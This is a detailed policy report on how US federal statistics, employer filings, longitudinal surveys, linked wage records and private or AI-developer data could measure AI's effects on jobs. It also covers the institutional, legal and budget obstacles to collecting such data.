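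In a little more than a year, over 160 companies filed WARN notices in New York and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, a sale or relocation. Employers across the country blamed AI for about 5% of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025. If 5% of the New York companies had done the same, about eight would have cited AI. This estimate is rough because the national figure is a share of job cuts, not companies, but it makes a complete absence of AI layoffs hard to believe.

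The question on New York's form is part of the problem. The state did not amend the law when it changed the form, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. It also has not made clear what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), an employment lawyer says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is guidance on both points.

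Other states have put the requirement into law. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's, signed in September, applies from July 2027, and the state will have to publish a summary every quarter. California's law keeps the existing size thresholds and penalties for layoff notices, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), so employers there still won't have to report smaller layoffs.

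New York's legislature went further in June, passing a bill to require annual reports on AI's effects from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Annual reports could cover positions left unfilled, which layoff notices cannot. Warner and Hawley's federal bill would require companies nationwide to report AI-related layoffs.

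The figures cited most often in the news come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. In November 2026 employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, or 28% of all cuts announced that month, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the number of cuts attributed to AI for the year to 142,393, about 21% of all announced cuts and 2.6 times the figure for the same months of 2025. Challenger has recorded 214,218 such cuts since 2023.

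These numbers vary widely from month to month because a few large companies can account for most of the cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that employers cited AI in 112,713 cuts from January through July. They cited it in fewer than 9,000 over the next three months combined. The 16-fold rise from October to November does not reflect an equal improvement in AI's ability to replace workers. Some announcements also cover cuts planned over several years. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts do not always happen, and Challenger does not verify the reasons employers give.

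The figures also don't show that AI has caused a general wave of layoffs. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% from the previous year, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). According to JOLTS, employers laid off or discharged more than twice that many people in July alone. At July's pace, there would be nearly 19 million layoffs and discharges in 11 months, and the cuts blamed on AI would equal less than 1% of them. Even the 21,000 cuts blamed on AI in November are far smaller than the margin of error for monthly layoffs, which is about 170,000 at the 90% confidence level.

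### What employer reports can still provide

The Challenger counts are a useful record of what companies say. Technology firms had been the main ones to cite AI, but in November consumer goods makers and insurers did so too. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its own cuts. Economists could treat this as a reason to look more closely at insurance jobs, without accepting the companies' explanation.

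Employers are a far better source for facts in their own records. BLS's monthly payroll survey provides employment figures by industry in less than a month. The law requires employers to file tax reports for unemployment insurance, so those reports cover nearly all employers. Employers can also describe how work is changing. BLS already asks them about the physical and mental demands of particular occupations in its Occupational Requirements Survey, and some observers have suggested using that survey to track how jobs change as AI spreads.

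The Congressional Research Service concludes that measuring AI's effects requires data on adoption, what workers do and employment by occupation. Employers could supply much of this without judging whether AI caused a particular hire or layoff. If a hospital reported when it began using AI for invoices and how many bookkeepers it employed before and after, economists could compare it with similar hospitals that had not adopted AI. They could also look at the billing companies that had lost the hospital's business.

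## What would following the same people, or their hours, add?

The Current Population Survey (CPS) can link a worker's answers over 16 months at most, and only if she doesn't move, but careers take longer than that to change. The senators' third request concerned the National Longitudinal Surveys (NLS), whose interviewers have followed some Americans since 1979. BLS has since proposed questions on AI for a survey the senators did not mention, which records how people spend a single day.

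### Two bookkeepers, ten years apart

Two hypothetical bookkeepers, Ana and Beth, are both 25 and do the same job at the same hospital for the same pay. Ana has AI match the invoices and uses the spare time to learn budgeting, while Beth matches them herself. Ten years later, Ana runs the hospital's budget office. Beth lost her job in the fourth year, spent seven months out of work and now earns less as a clerk at an insurance company.

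Interviewers who spoke to Ana and Beth only once, today, would record two employed bookkeepers, one of whom used AI. Interviewers who drew a new sample ten years later might find a budget manager and an insurance clerk, but could not tell how either had used AI at 25. Both sets of results would be the same if Beth had become the manager and Ana the clerk.

Suppose that half of 100 bookkeepers use AI today, and that half of the 100 are in better-paid work ten years later. If 40 of the 50 users moved up and only 10 of the 50 non-users did, AI users were more likely to move up. If 25 from each group moved up, there was no connection. Two separate surveys, however large, would show the same results in both cases: 50% using AI today and 50% in better-paid work ten years later.

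Repeated interviews do not prove that AI made the difference, because Ana may have been the more ambitious of the two before she used it. The NLS help with this more than most surveys because interviewers first meet people as teenagers. They record schooling and family background, and test cognitive skills, before most of them have had a proper job. An economist could therefore compare Ana with non-users who had similar test scores at 14, though ambition is harder to measure.

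### Who is in the surveys now

The National Longitudinal Surveys (NLS) began in 1966 with separate groups of older men, younger men, mature women and young women. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now follows two youth cohorts, each named after the year it started, and describes both in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Interviewers questioned the 1979 cohort every year until 1994 and have done so every two years since. The 1997 cohort moved to the same two-year cycle in 2011. Researchers published 153 journal articles using NLS data in fiscal year 2025.

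| Cohort | People at the start | Age at the start | Age at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLSY79 | 12,686 | 14–21 | 63–70 |
| NLSY97 | About 9,000 | 12–16 | 43–47 |
| NLSY27 (planned) | About 17,000 | 11–17 | 11–17 |

The three cohorts would include almost nobody aged 18 to 42 at the end of 2027. The people left out include the workers in their early twenties whose employment fell in the payroll data. The new cohort could show what happens to the people who come after them, but it won't include the graduates of 2026.

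### How far the new cohort had got

In the letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, the senators wrote of "establishing a new cohort", but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had already been working on one for years. Congress told the agency to start planning in fiscal year 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to the BLS *Timeline for NLSY27 Cohort Development*. The first interviews were then due in 2026, according to the BLS *Request for Comment* (2022), and early documents call the cohort NLSY26. The start was later delayed by a year.

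The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes the plan. RTI International, a contractor, would begin looking for eligible households in August 2027 and start interviewing about 17,000 young people and their parents or caregivers that autumn. It would collect Social Security numbers so it could find people again after they moved. The Bureau's *Information for NLSY27 Participants* gives the age range as 11 to 17 and tells families to expect contact every one to two years.

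The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2025) shows how much work it takes to start a cohort. It describes a pretest planned for early 2026 with about 800 young people. Staff expected to approach 13,381 homes, screen 6,088 of them with a short questionnaire, and find 1,218 with someone of the right age. They would select 895 of those households to reach 800 interviews. At the same rates, and with one young person per household, 17,000 interviews would require approaching more than 200,000 homes. Interviewing siblings would reduce that number.

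It is unclear whether the questionnaire covers AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) finished designing it in fiscal year 2025, which ended five months before the senators wrote. According to the pretest notice, the content will be consistent with the first NLSY97 interviews, with updated language and some questions added or removed. Neither the notice nor the timeline mentions AI. In an earlier review of what the cohort should cover, BLS listed "use of technology" among the topics that had grown in importance, so a question on AI would fit the design. The same review found that no topic from the older cohorts had become less important, so there is no obvious topic to drop. BLS could still add a few questions, since a pretest is meant to allow changes before the real interviews.

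The bigger risk is that there will be no interviews. In April 2026, a month after the senators' letter, BLS proposed in its 2027 budget request to suspend work on the new cohort. This would save $14.5 million, about 2% of the agency's 2026 appropriation but more than a third of the total cut it proposed. BLS said the suspension would avoid further reductions to its other programs. The privacy assessment, signed the same month, still listed August 2027 as the start of recruitment, during the budget year when work would stop.

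Congress does not have to agree. For 2026 it provided $708.5 million for BLS, when the administration had asked for $648 million. But even a suspension of a year or two would do lasting damage, because interviewers could not go back and test these teenagers at 14, though they could recruit a later group.

### Which questions, and when they would pay off

The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted eight questions on generative AI for the new cohort. Everyone would say whether they had used it in the past year for their job or schoolwork, how often, and whether they used it elsewhere. Workers would describe their employer's attitude, on a scale from "required or expected" to "formally prohibited", and say whether AI had changed their tasks. Students would describe their school's attitude. Both groups would say how they expected AI to affect their job prospects.

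These questions would take perhaps a minute and a half of a 90-minute interview. The ones about schools are useful because most of the cohort will be in school for the first rounds. If some schools ban AI and others require it, economists could later compare the careers of their students, who had little choice about using it. That comparison would be fairer than one between keen users and everyone else, although schools with different rules may also differ in money and teaching.

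Two details of the draft need fixing. Students could answer that AI will have "no effect" on their prospects, but the draft does not give workers that option. A student who expected no effect would have to change her answer once she got a job, even if she had not changed her mind. The draft also asks only about AI use in the past year. If interviews are two years apart, the answers would miss every second year, and someone could start using AI, lose her job and stop using it without ever reporting any use.

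The main drawback is the wait. The oldest members of the cohort will turn 22 in 2032 and the youngest in 2038, so the survey cannot settle the present argument about young graduates. AI will also have changed by then, so answers given in 2027 about chatbots may be of little help in understanding the tools people use at work in the 2030s.

It would not provide figures for individual occupations either. Even if all 17,000 people stayed in the survey and found work, an occupation with 350,000 of the country's roughly 160 million workers would include only about 37 of them.

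The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal covers only a new youth cohort, which the foundation accepts is better suited to studying how people start their careers than to measuring AI's effects on older workers. BLS could measure some of those effects sooner by questioning people it already follows. It plans to begin another round of NLSY97 interviews in fiscal year 2027, when most of that cohort will be in their mid-forties. If BLS added a few questions on AI, economists could combine the answers with three decades of work history and look for effects within a few years.

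However, Dworak-Fisher (2026), in *Nonsubstantive Change Request for Round 22*, asked to shorten the latest round of the older survey, the NLSY97, from the usual 10 to 12 months to about six, and to contact people only by telephone. Interviewers will find it harder to reach anyone who has moved or doesn't pick up. Losing people matters more here than in a survey that draws a new sample each time, because nobody can replace a person whose history goes back to 1997. If the workers who lose their jobs are the ones who drop out, the survey will understate the harm to workers.

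### What a diary of one day can show

Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey instead speak to each person once, about a single day. Each month they interview about 600 people aged 15 and over from households that have recently finished their time in the CPS. Each person goes through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and reports each activity, how long it lasted and where it took place. A bookkeeper might say that she got up at 6:30, ate until 7, drove until 8 and worked until noon.

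A diary has advantages over a question about a typical week because people remember yesterday fairly well and find it harder to exaggerate one activity when all of them have to add up to 24 hours. Each person also answers only for herself, not for the whole household as in the CPS.

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments on AI questions that it plans to ask alongside the American Time Use Survey diary for two years from January 2027. According to FedScoop, the agency wants to know whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks, how use differs between demographic and occupational groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. The reason, according to an extract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), is that no federal survey yet links a person's AI use to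 a detailed record of what they do.

How much economists can learn from the link depends on the wording of the new questions, which BLS offered to send to anyone who asked. The diary normally records a morning at the office as one activity, work, so a bookkeeper who spends two hours of it using a chatbot and a colleague who never opens one would have identical entries. If the new questions ask only whether someone used AI that day, economists will be able to compare the two workers' hours but not see when the bookkeeper used AI.

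The White House's Office of Management and Budget has to clear the questions before BLS can use them. It approved the main survey for continued collection on 29 September 2025 (Woods and Denton, 2025, *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*), but BLS submitted the AI questions as a new collection. BLS was still seeking clearance in July, and comments closed on 8 September, less than four months before the planned start. As of early December, there was no known approval.

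If the questions go ahead, they will be most useful for finding whether people who use AI work shorter days. They cannot provide a direct check on the time savings that workers reported in the Census Bureau's household pulse survey, because a diary doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without AI.

Even a real reduction in hours would be hard to detect. Two years of interviews would produce about 14,400 diaries, many of them from people who are retired, in school or off work that day. Suppose that 4,000 diaries describe a day on which the person worked, half of them from AI users, and that working time typically varies by three hours around the average. The margin of error for the difference between users and non-users would be about 11 minutes a day. Saving an hour a week amounts to 12 minutes a day over five days, so the survey would only just detect it, and only if AI users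 worked less by the full amount of time they saved. In Denmark, most AI users spent the saved time on other tasks.

The diary sample is too small to study most occupations. If three-fifths of the people interviewed have jobs, two years of diaries would include about 19 workers from an occupation of 350,000.

The time-use survey is even weaker on job losses. Because its sample comes from the CPS, an economist could look up whether someone who reported using AI in the spring of 2027 had changed jobs since early 2026. But that person may have started using AI only after changing jobs, perhaps because the new employer provided it. To learn whether AI users go on to lose their jobs, interviewers would have to call them back a year later, which the survey does not do.

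## Could linked records and company data do better than new survey questions?

Linked records and company data could do better than new survey questions at counting jobs by occupation. In any month, the Current Population Survey (CPS) reaches about 100 workers in an occupation of 350,000, while employers report the pay of nearly all 350,000 to state governments every quarter. Most of those reports omit the worker's occupation, and none show whether they use AI at work. The senators also asked the agencies to link data they already hold and to form partnerships with "non-public entities", and either could supply the missing information on AI.

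### From the hospital's payroll to the Census Bureau

States need to know people's past earnings to pay unemployment benefits, so employers send a state agency a wage record for each employee every quarter. The states pass these records to the Census Bureau, which combines them in its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) program, whose data link workers to employers (Beech, 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*).

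If a bookkeeper earns $12,000 at a hospital between January and March 2027, the hospital reports her pay to the state after the quarter ends. The Census Bureau uses her Social Security number to add details such as her age and to link this record with those from her earlier and later jobs. If she leaves the hospital at the end of March and joins an insurance company in October, an economist can see two quarters with no pay and then her new earnings, without anyone having to interview her.

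However, the records do not show the reason for the gap. She may have looked for work, gone back to school or cared for a parent. Most records also omit hours worked, so if her pay falls from $12,000 to $9,000 a quarter, an economist cannot tell a pay cut from a cut in hours.

The Census Bureau uses the linked data to publish the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover employment, earnings, hires and separations by industry, place and age. *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker's study of young workers in AI-exposed industries, uses these figures. The hiring rate for these workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because fewer of them were employed. If an industry goes from 100 young workers and 20 hires a quarter to 85 young workers and 17 hires, the rate is 20% both times, even though employers are hiring three fewer people.

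Beech puts the delay in the linked data at four to six months, and *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) puts the delay in the published indicators at about nine months. Either delay is too long to catch a sudden wave of layoffs, which the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) would show in about a month. Goldschlag, an economist at EIG who used to work at the Census Bureau, would add data from the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states send the reports to the directory at least twice a month. The directory also contains claims for unemployment benefits.

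### The missing occupation

LEHD includes the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation. The Foundation for American Innovation wants states to collect enhanced wage records, which would add occupation, hours and work location. Their main advantage is coverage. In an occupation with 35,000 young workers, a 19% shortfall would be 6,650 people in complete wage records but about two in the CPS sample. Goldschlag agrees that occupation belongs in the administrative records, but unlike the foundation, he would also ask employers in JOLTS to count AI-related layoffs.

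Washington state already requires employers to report occupation codes. Beech writes that a growing number of states collect extra details such as job titles, hours or job locations, though most do not. Washington's records can show what happens to bookkeepers in Seattle, but a national count would need nearly all states to collect the same information in the same way.

Payroll systems usually contain job titles, which are hard to turn into occupation codes. An "account specialist" may keep the books, sell to customers or answer complaints, and somebody has to choose among more than 800 codes. Complete coverage removes sampling error but not coding errors. If employers changed their payroll software and 5% of the workers in an occupation of 350,000 ended up under a different code, the records would show the occupation losing 17,500 jobs even though nobody had left.

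The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that language models could match job titles to occupation codes. That would save employers work, but a newer model might assign different codes to the same titles, so statisticians would have to recode the older records too.

Goldschlag also describes an approach that needs no help from employers or states. People write their occupation on their federal income tax returns, and researchers have made progress in turning these entries into usable codes. The Census Bureau could then match each person's code to their wage records. This would cover the whole country at once, but people file only once a year, so the return of someone who changed occupation twice in 2027 would probably show only one of their occupations. Beech notes that tax data can also take a year or more to become available for research.

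Federal officials have little direct authority over wage records because state agencies collect them. The Foundation for American Innovation sees three options. Congress could require states to collect data on workers' occupations and hours, Congress could pay states to modernize their systems, or federal officials could write model legislation and technical standards for states to adopt voluntarily.

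House appropriators have backed a version of the last and mildest option. Their draft for fiscal year 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common data standards for enhanced wage records, according to the foundation. Common standards would make states' figures comparable, and a company with staff in 20 states would not have to prepare 20 kinds of report. The standards would not require any state to start collecting data on workers' occupations.

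### Who is missing from wage records

Wage records cover only employees, so they leave out independent contractors, including people whom employers wrongly classify as contractors. If the hospital's bookkeeper becomes self-employed and does the same work for three clinics, she disappears from the records, just as she would if she lost her job and found no other work.

Such moves may be common in the occupations that AI affects most. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, told a Senate subcommittee that the number of self-employed people without staff rose 20% between 2022–23 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, but hardly changed in the ten least exposed. AI may make it easier to work alone by doing research and drafting that used to take colleagues, or people may work for themselves because firms will not hire them. The figures cannot distinguish between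 these explanations or show that AI caused the increase, but they suggest that some of the work missing from payrolls has moved to self-employment. Tax forms that report contractors' income could fill part of this gap, again with a long delay.

Graduates who have never had a job are also missing. The Census Bureau partly makes up for this by linking some colleges' records to later employment and earnings, so an economist can compare how accounting and nursing graduates fared. But the bureau needs agreements with individual colleges, and coverage varies widely between states.

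### Joining AI use to employment records

Even complete wage records would not show which employers use AI. Joining them to the answers in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) would take four steps:

1. Match each business that answered the AI question to its wage records, including those from all its workplaces and all the states where it operates.
2. Separate AI users from non-users, and note when each user started.
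3. For each user, find non-users in the same industry and state that were of similar size and had grown at a similar pace in earlier years.
4. Compare how employment, hiring, separations and pay changed in the two groups.

Suppose some hospitals start using AI and similar hospitals do not. The table shows how many workers under 25 the average hospital in each group might employ.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
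|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that started using AI | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Similar hospitals without AI | 40 | 39 | −1 |

The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes, a loss of three young workers per hospital, or 7.5% of the original number. If the wage records included occupations, an economist could repeat the comparison for bookkeepers alone.

Unlike the senators' JOLTS question, this comparison would not rely on employers' judgments about AI's role. Goldschlag expects those judgments to become less reliable the longer a business uses AI, because AI's effects become harder to separate from those of other investments the business makes in the meantime.

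The sample would be large. About 117,000 businesses answered BTOS during the second AI supplement, and if 18% of them used AI, the comparison would include about 21,000 AI users. Linking would also help with the survey's low response rate, because the Census Bureau has employment records for businesses that did not answer and could check whether they had been growing faster or slower than those that did.

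As of August 2026, the bureau had not linked the AI answers in either BTOS or the Annual Business Survey to LEHD, according to Beech. A month earlier, Palagashvili had suggested to a subcommittee that Congress direct the bureau to do so. The subcommittee's chair, Jim Banks, and its senior Democrat, John Hickenlooper, had both signed the March letter.

### Why the comparison would not prove cause

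The closest study to this comparison is *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), by economists from the Census Bureau and several universities. It links firms' answers to the Annual Business Survey, about their use of AI, robots and other technologies in 2016–2018, with records of employment at the same firms' workplaces going back to 1978.

Firms that used AI or robots were already larger and growing faster decades before either technology spread. From 1978 to 1998, employment at the workplaces of future robot users grew 0.8% a year faster than elsewhere. The difference shrank to 0.4% a year between 1999 and 2018, as robots became more common. The study therefore suggests that growing firms adopt new technology, rather than growing because of it. At the earlier pace, robot users would pull ahead by about 8% in ten years, and an economist who saw only those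 ten years might credit the robots.

Matching businesses on past growth, as in the third step above, would remove some of this bias. But it could not account for businesses' plans. For example, a hospital might have already decided to shrink its billing office when it bought the software.

Acemoglu and colleagues also did not know when firms had started using each technology. BTOS would be better because its repeated questionnaires would let economists work out, to within three months, when many firms adopted AI. They would have to be careful around November 2025, when the wording changed, because a business that answered "no" in October and "yes" in December may have been using AI for its marketing all along.

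The comparison would also be misleading if AI users took customers from non-users. Suppose a translation agency adopts AI and grows from 100 workers to 105, while a rival without AI loses business and shrinks from 100 to 90. The method would show AI adding 15 jobs at the first agency, although the two agencies together lost five.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* combines survey answers with company accounts for more than 12,000 European firms to estimate AI's causal effects. A firm's decision to adopt AI may depend on how well it is doing, so the researchers used the adoption rate among similar American firms instead. They found that AI raised labor productivity by 4% and did not reduce employment at the firms that used it. The method works only if American adoption rates are unrelated to anything else that affects European firms' employment, such as growing demand for an industry's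 products in both places.

A French study joined a government technology survey to linked employer-employee records for 2018–2020, as the Census Bureau could do with BTOS. According to the summary in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), firms that adopted AI tended to have higher employment and sales, but the relationship was slightly negative for AI in administrative processes. A yes-or-no question about AI would not have shown this difference. The BTOS supplements ask which business functions use AI, so they would be more useful to link than the regular survey.

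### What payroll and job-posting companies can add

Some companies already have data that the agencies lack. ADP's payroll records include both age and occupation, and researchers published figures for June 2026 by mid-August. But they are still working out how to process the data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that, after improvements to the processing, the basic patterns were similar, but estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring were more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. If the Census Bureau added occupations to its linked data, outside economists could check such results in its secure research centers. Goldschlag thinks the agencies would then not need to partner with a company like ADP, though they would have to wait longer.

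Gusto, a payroll company, has made its own version of the BTOS link. *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* compares 1,593 Gusto customers that reported using AI in April 2025 with 669 that knew about AI but had not adopted it. Leaving out businesses unfamiliar with AI makes the two groups more alike, but growing businesses may still be readier to try new technology, which is also a problem in the Census study.

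Spending records can provide clues about people missing from wage records. Goldschlag cites a study of payments through Ramp, in which businesses that relied more on online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork, cut their spending there as they spent more on AI. A freelancer who lost work this way would not appear in wage records before or after the loss.

Job advertisements are available sooner than almost any other data. The National Labor Exchange, a database run by state workforce agencies and an employers' association, updates its listings daily, and private firms such as Lightcast and Revelio sell similar data. Goldschlag describes a study in which firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI later hired fewer junior workers.

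But some advertisements are for jobs that do not exist. According to a 2024 analysis cited by Beech, employers never intended to fill 18% to 22% of online listings. If that share rose from 18% to 22% while the number of listings stayed at 100, real openings would fall from 82 to 78, but the data would show no change. Private firms also rarely let outsiders check how they collect and clean their listings. No database includes jobs people get through a friend.

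### What AI developers can see

AI developers have the most direct evidence of how people use their products. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, to workers' roles and to the finances of public companies. One part of the analysis covers more than 1,500 organizations and 17 million messages. Having workers' roles meant the researchers did not have to guess a user's job from the conversation. The need to guess is a serious weakness of other chat records.

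Five researchers, all affiliated with OpenAI, found especially heavy use of its enterprise product among early-career workers. That does not show whether these workers' employers hire fewer early-career people, although OpenAI's data on roles could be a good starting point for finding out. The study includes only organizations that buy the product, and the public companies among them tend to be larger and spend more on research.

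Anthropic's data have similar limits. Its Economic Index sorts people's conversations with Claude by task. In the first edition, software development and writing made up about half of usage. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) also examines businesses' use of Claude through their own software and finds that most of it is for tasks typical of the information sector. These figures partly reflect who chooses Claude. If a hospital moved its bookkeepers from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic would record less AI use in bookkeeping and OpenAI would record more, though the bookkeepers' work had not changed.

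Each developer also decides how to define a task and how to tell whether AI did the work or helped someone do it. Changing those definitions between editions can create a break in the figures, as the new BTOS wording did. Goldschlag wants the large developers to agree on a standard method and get help from the statistical agencies.

Companies have their own reasons to publish data. An AI developer may benefit if customers believe their competitors all use AI, and if legislators believe AI helps workers more than it replaces them. The published figures may still be accurate, but the companies choose which ones to release. They can also stop publishing at any time, and a series that ended in 2028 would be little help in understanding what happened to workers in 2030.

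Privacy is another obstacle, because conversations can contain medical records or trade secrets. Goldschlag's data-sharing proposal would avoid most of this problem by leaving the conversations out. A developer would give the Census Bureau a list of its business customers. The bureau would match the list to its employment records, much as it already does with companies named on patents, and publish only totals. It would learn which businesses pay for AI without relying on a survey that most of them don't answer, but it would miss free accounts and AI built into other software.

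Even the bureau's published totals have gaps, because it withholds figures that might reveal confidential information. About 28% of the state-level figures in BTOS are missing for this reason. Tables that also divided workers by occupation and employers by AI use would probably have more gaps, so only researchers with access to the underlying records could answer the most detailed questions.

### The AI Workforce Research Hub

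The Trump administration had its own plan to combine public and private data. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to "lead a sustained Federal effort" to evaluate AI's effects on workers (quoted in GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis were to collaborate. The hub would publish regular analyses and prepare for scenarios with smaller or larger effects from AI.

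The Department of Labor's undated blog post *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* gave the hub's planned launch date as January, presumably January 2026. At the end of April the hub had still not opened. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said it would go public in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). He promised evidence on adoption, productivity and demand for different jobs, some of it from companies that had never shared such data with the government. He hoped the hub would become "the central source of truth" about AI and work.

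Keith Sonderling, then the deputy secretary, put more emphasis on training that spring. The Labor Department's new hub would include its AI literacy guide and other resources from the department and its partners, according to GovCIO's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. Those resources may help employers and colleges, but the senators could not use them to count the jobs AI had created or eliminated.

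In July 2026 the Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page still described the hub in the future tense. The page listed 41 founding partners that had committed to share "data and insights". The partners included the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, the payroll and personnel software companies UKG and Workday, large employers such as Walmart, and the AI developers OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Neither ADP nor Anthropic was on the list, although much of the research on young workers relies on their data.

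The department could, in principle, work with those partners to compare AI use with hiring at the same companies, but much depends on what the partners hand over. A company could keep a promise to share "insights" by sending a summary of its own findings, which outsiders could not check. Linking records would require businesses' names or tax numbers, neither of which appears on the page.

In August, Beech, who worked on technology policy at the Labor Department under President Biden, still described the hub as a plan. As of early December 2026, it did not appear to have launched or published any data. On 2 December, a task force led by two of the hub's founding partners, NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project, issued 19 recommendations on AI and work. These included proposals on labor data for the government and others to design or carry out within 12 to 24 months, according to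 EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action Within an Ideal 12- to 24-Month* (2026).

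## What has stood between the request and new data?

By early December 2026, nine months after the senators sent their letter, the only known public response was a Labor Department spokesperson's remark in March that the department was reviewing it. The agencies may have answered in private.

Two of the three officials the senators wrote to no longer hold their posts. Lori Chavez-DeRemer left the Labor Department in April after several allegations that she had abused her position, according to *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department* (Freking, 2026). Her deputy, Keith Sonderling, ran the department until the Senate confirmed him as secretary on 30 September, by 47 votes to 41. William Wiatrowski was acting commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) until 7 August, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47, according to *Veteran economist, insider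 Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). BLS therefore had no permanent head for the first five months after the letter, when it would have had to decide whether to start drafting questions.

Matsumoto is an inflation expert who joined BLS in 2015. He told senators in June that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance along with the supporting research. These rules protect the figures from political meddling, but they also prevent him from quickly adding a question at a senator's request.

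George Cook still runs the Census Bureau. A letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026) gives his full title as "Deputy Under Secretary, Performing the Non-Exclusive Functions and Duties of the Director". As of mid-November, the Senate had not confirmed him and he still held his other job at the Commerce Department, according to *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader* (Schneider, 2026).

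### How a question gets into a federal survey

Agencies usually begin by drafting a question and running a small test, in which researchers ask people to explain how they understood it. The Paperwork Reduction Act then sets much of the timetable. It applies whenever a federal agency asks ten or more people the same questions, and it gives the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) the final decision.

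| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Draft and test the question | Often several months, with no legal limit |
| Publish a notice and collect public comments | 60 days |
| Revise the question and submit it to OMB, with a second notice | 30 days for further comments |
| OMB decides | Up to 60 days after the submission, including those 30 |
| Approval expires | After three years at most |

The whole process commonly takes six to nine months. If BLS had started drafting questions for the Current Population Survey (CPS) the day after the senators wrote, spent three months testing them and taken a month to revise them after the first comments, OMB would have had to decide by early November. Interviewers could then have asked the questions around the end of the year. The law therefore explains a delay of months, but not why BLS had not announced any AI questions for the CPS by December.

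Agencies can also move much faster. In May 2020, two months after the pandemic closed offices, CPS interviewers were asking people whether they had worked from home because of the pandemic. The act allows emergency approvals for such cases. In October 2026, the Census Bureau reworded the AI question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) within weeks of the president's order to use the term "superintelligence". The senators' letter had neither an emergency nor a presidential order behind it.

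The length of the CPS interview is a more lasting obstacle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked BLS about adding questions on gig work. According to GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), BLS officials said that new questions would need extensive testing, cost a significant amount and force cuts to other parts of the survey. They were exploring an occasional supplement instead. Monthly questions on AI would presumably raise the same objections.

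Even after approval, results can take a year, as they did for the second BTOS supplement on AI.

### Money and staff

Congress funds BLS by fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from the *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations.

| Fiscal year | BLS funding |
|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $704.0 million |
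| 2026, enacted | $708.5 million |
| 2027, administration's request | $668.0 million |
| 2027, House committee's bill | $716.5 million |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) went from 2,019 staff in 2025 to 1,773 in 2026, a drop of 12%, while its funding rose by less than 1%. These staff figures come from its budget documents and are full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one. Many experienced economists and statisticians left in the mass layoffs and resignations of federal workers in 2025, Mutikani reports, and at the start of 2026 more than a third of senior posts were vacant. BLS has begun to hire again, but mostly for entry-level jobs, and new graduates cannot easily replace people who have redesigned a survey, though they can help run an established one.

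The staff losses drew more attention in the summer. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) described both BLS and the Census Bureau as hard hit and reported experts' warnings that the agencies could not quickly replace the lost expertise. Two weeks later, Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, pressed for a September hearing on staff losses and vacant leadership posts, according to *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026).

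The administration's 2027 budget request would cut BLS funding by $40.5 million, or 5.7%. The largest known saving comes from suspending the new youth cohort of the National Longitudinal Surveys.

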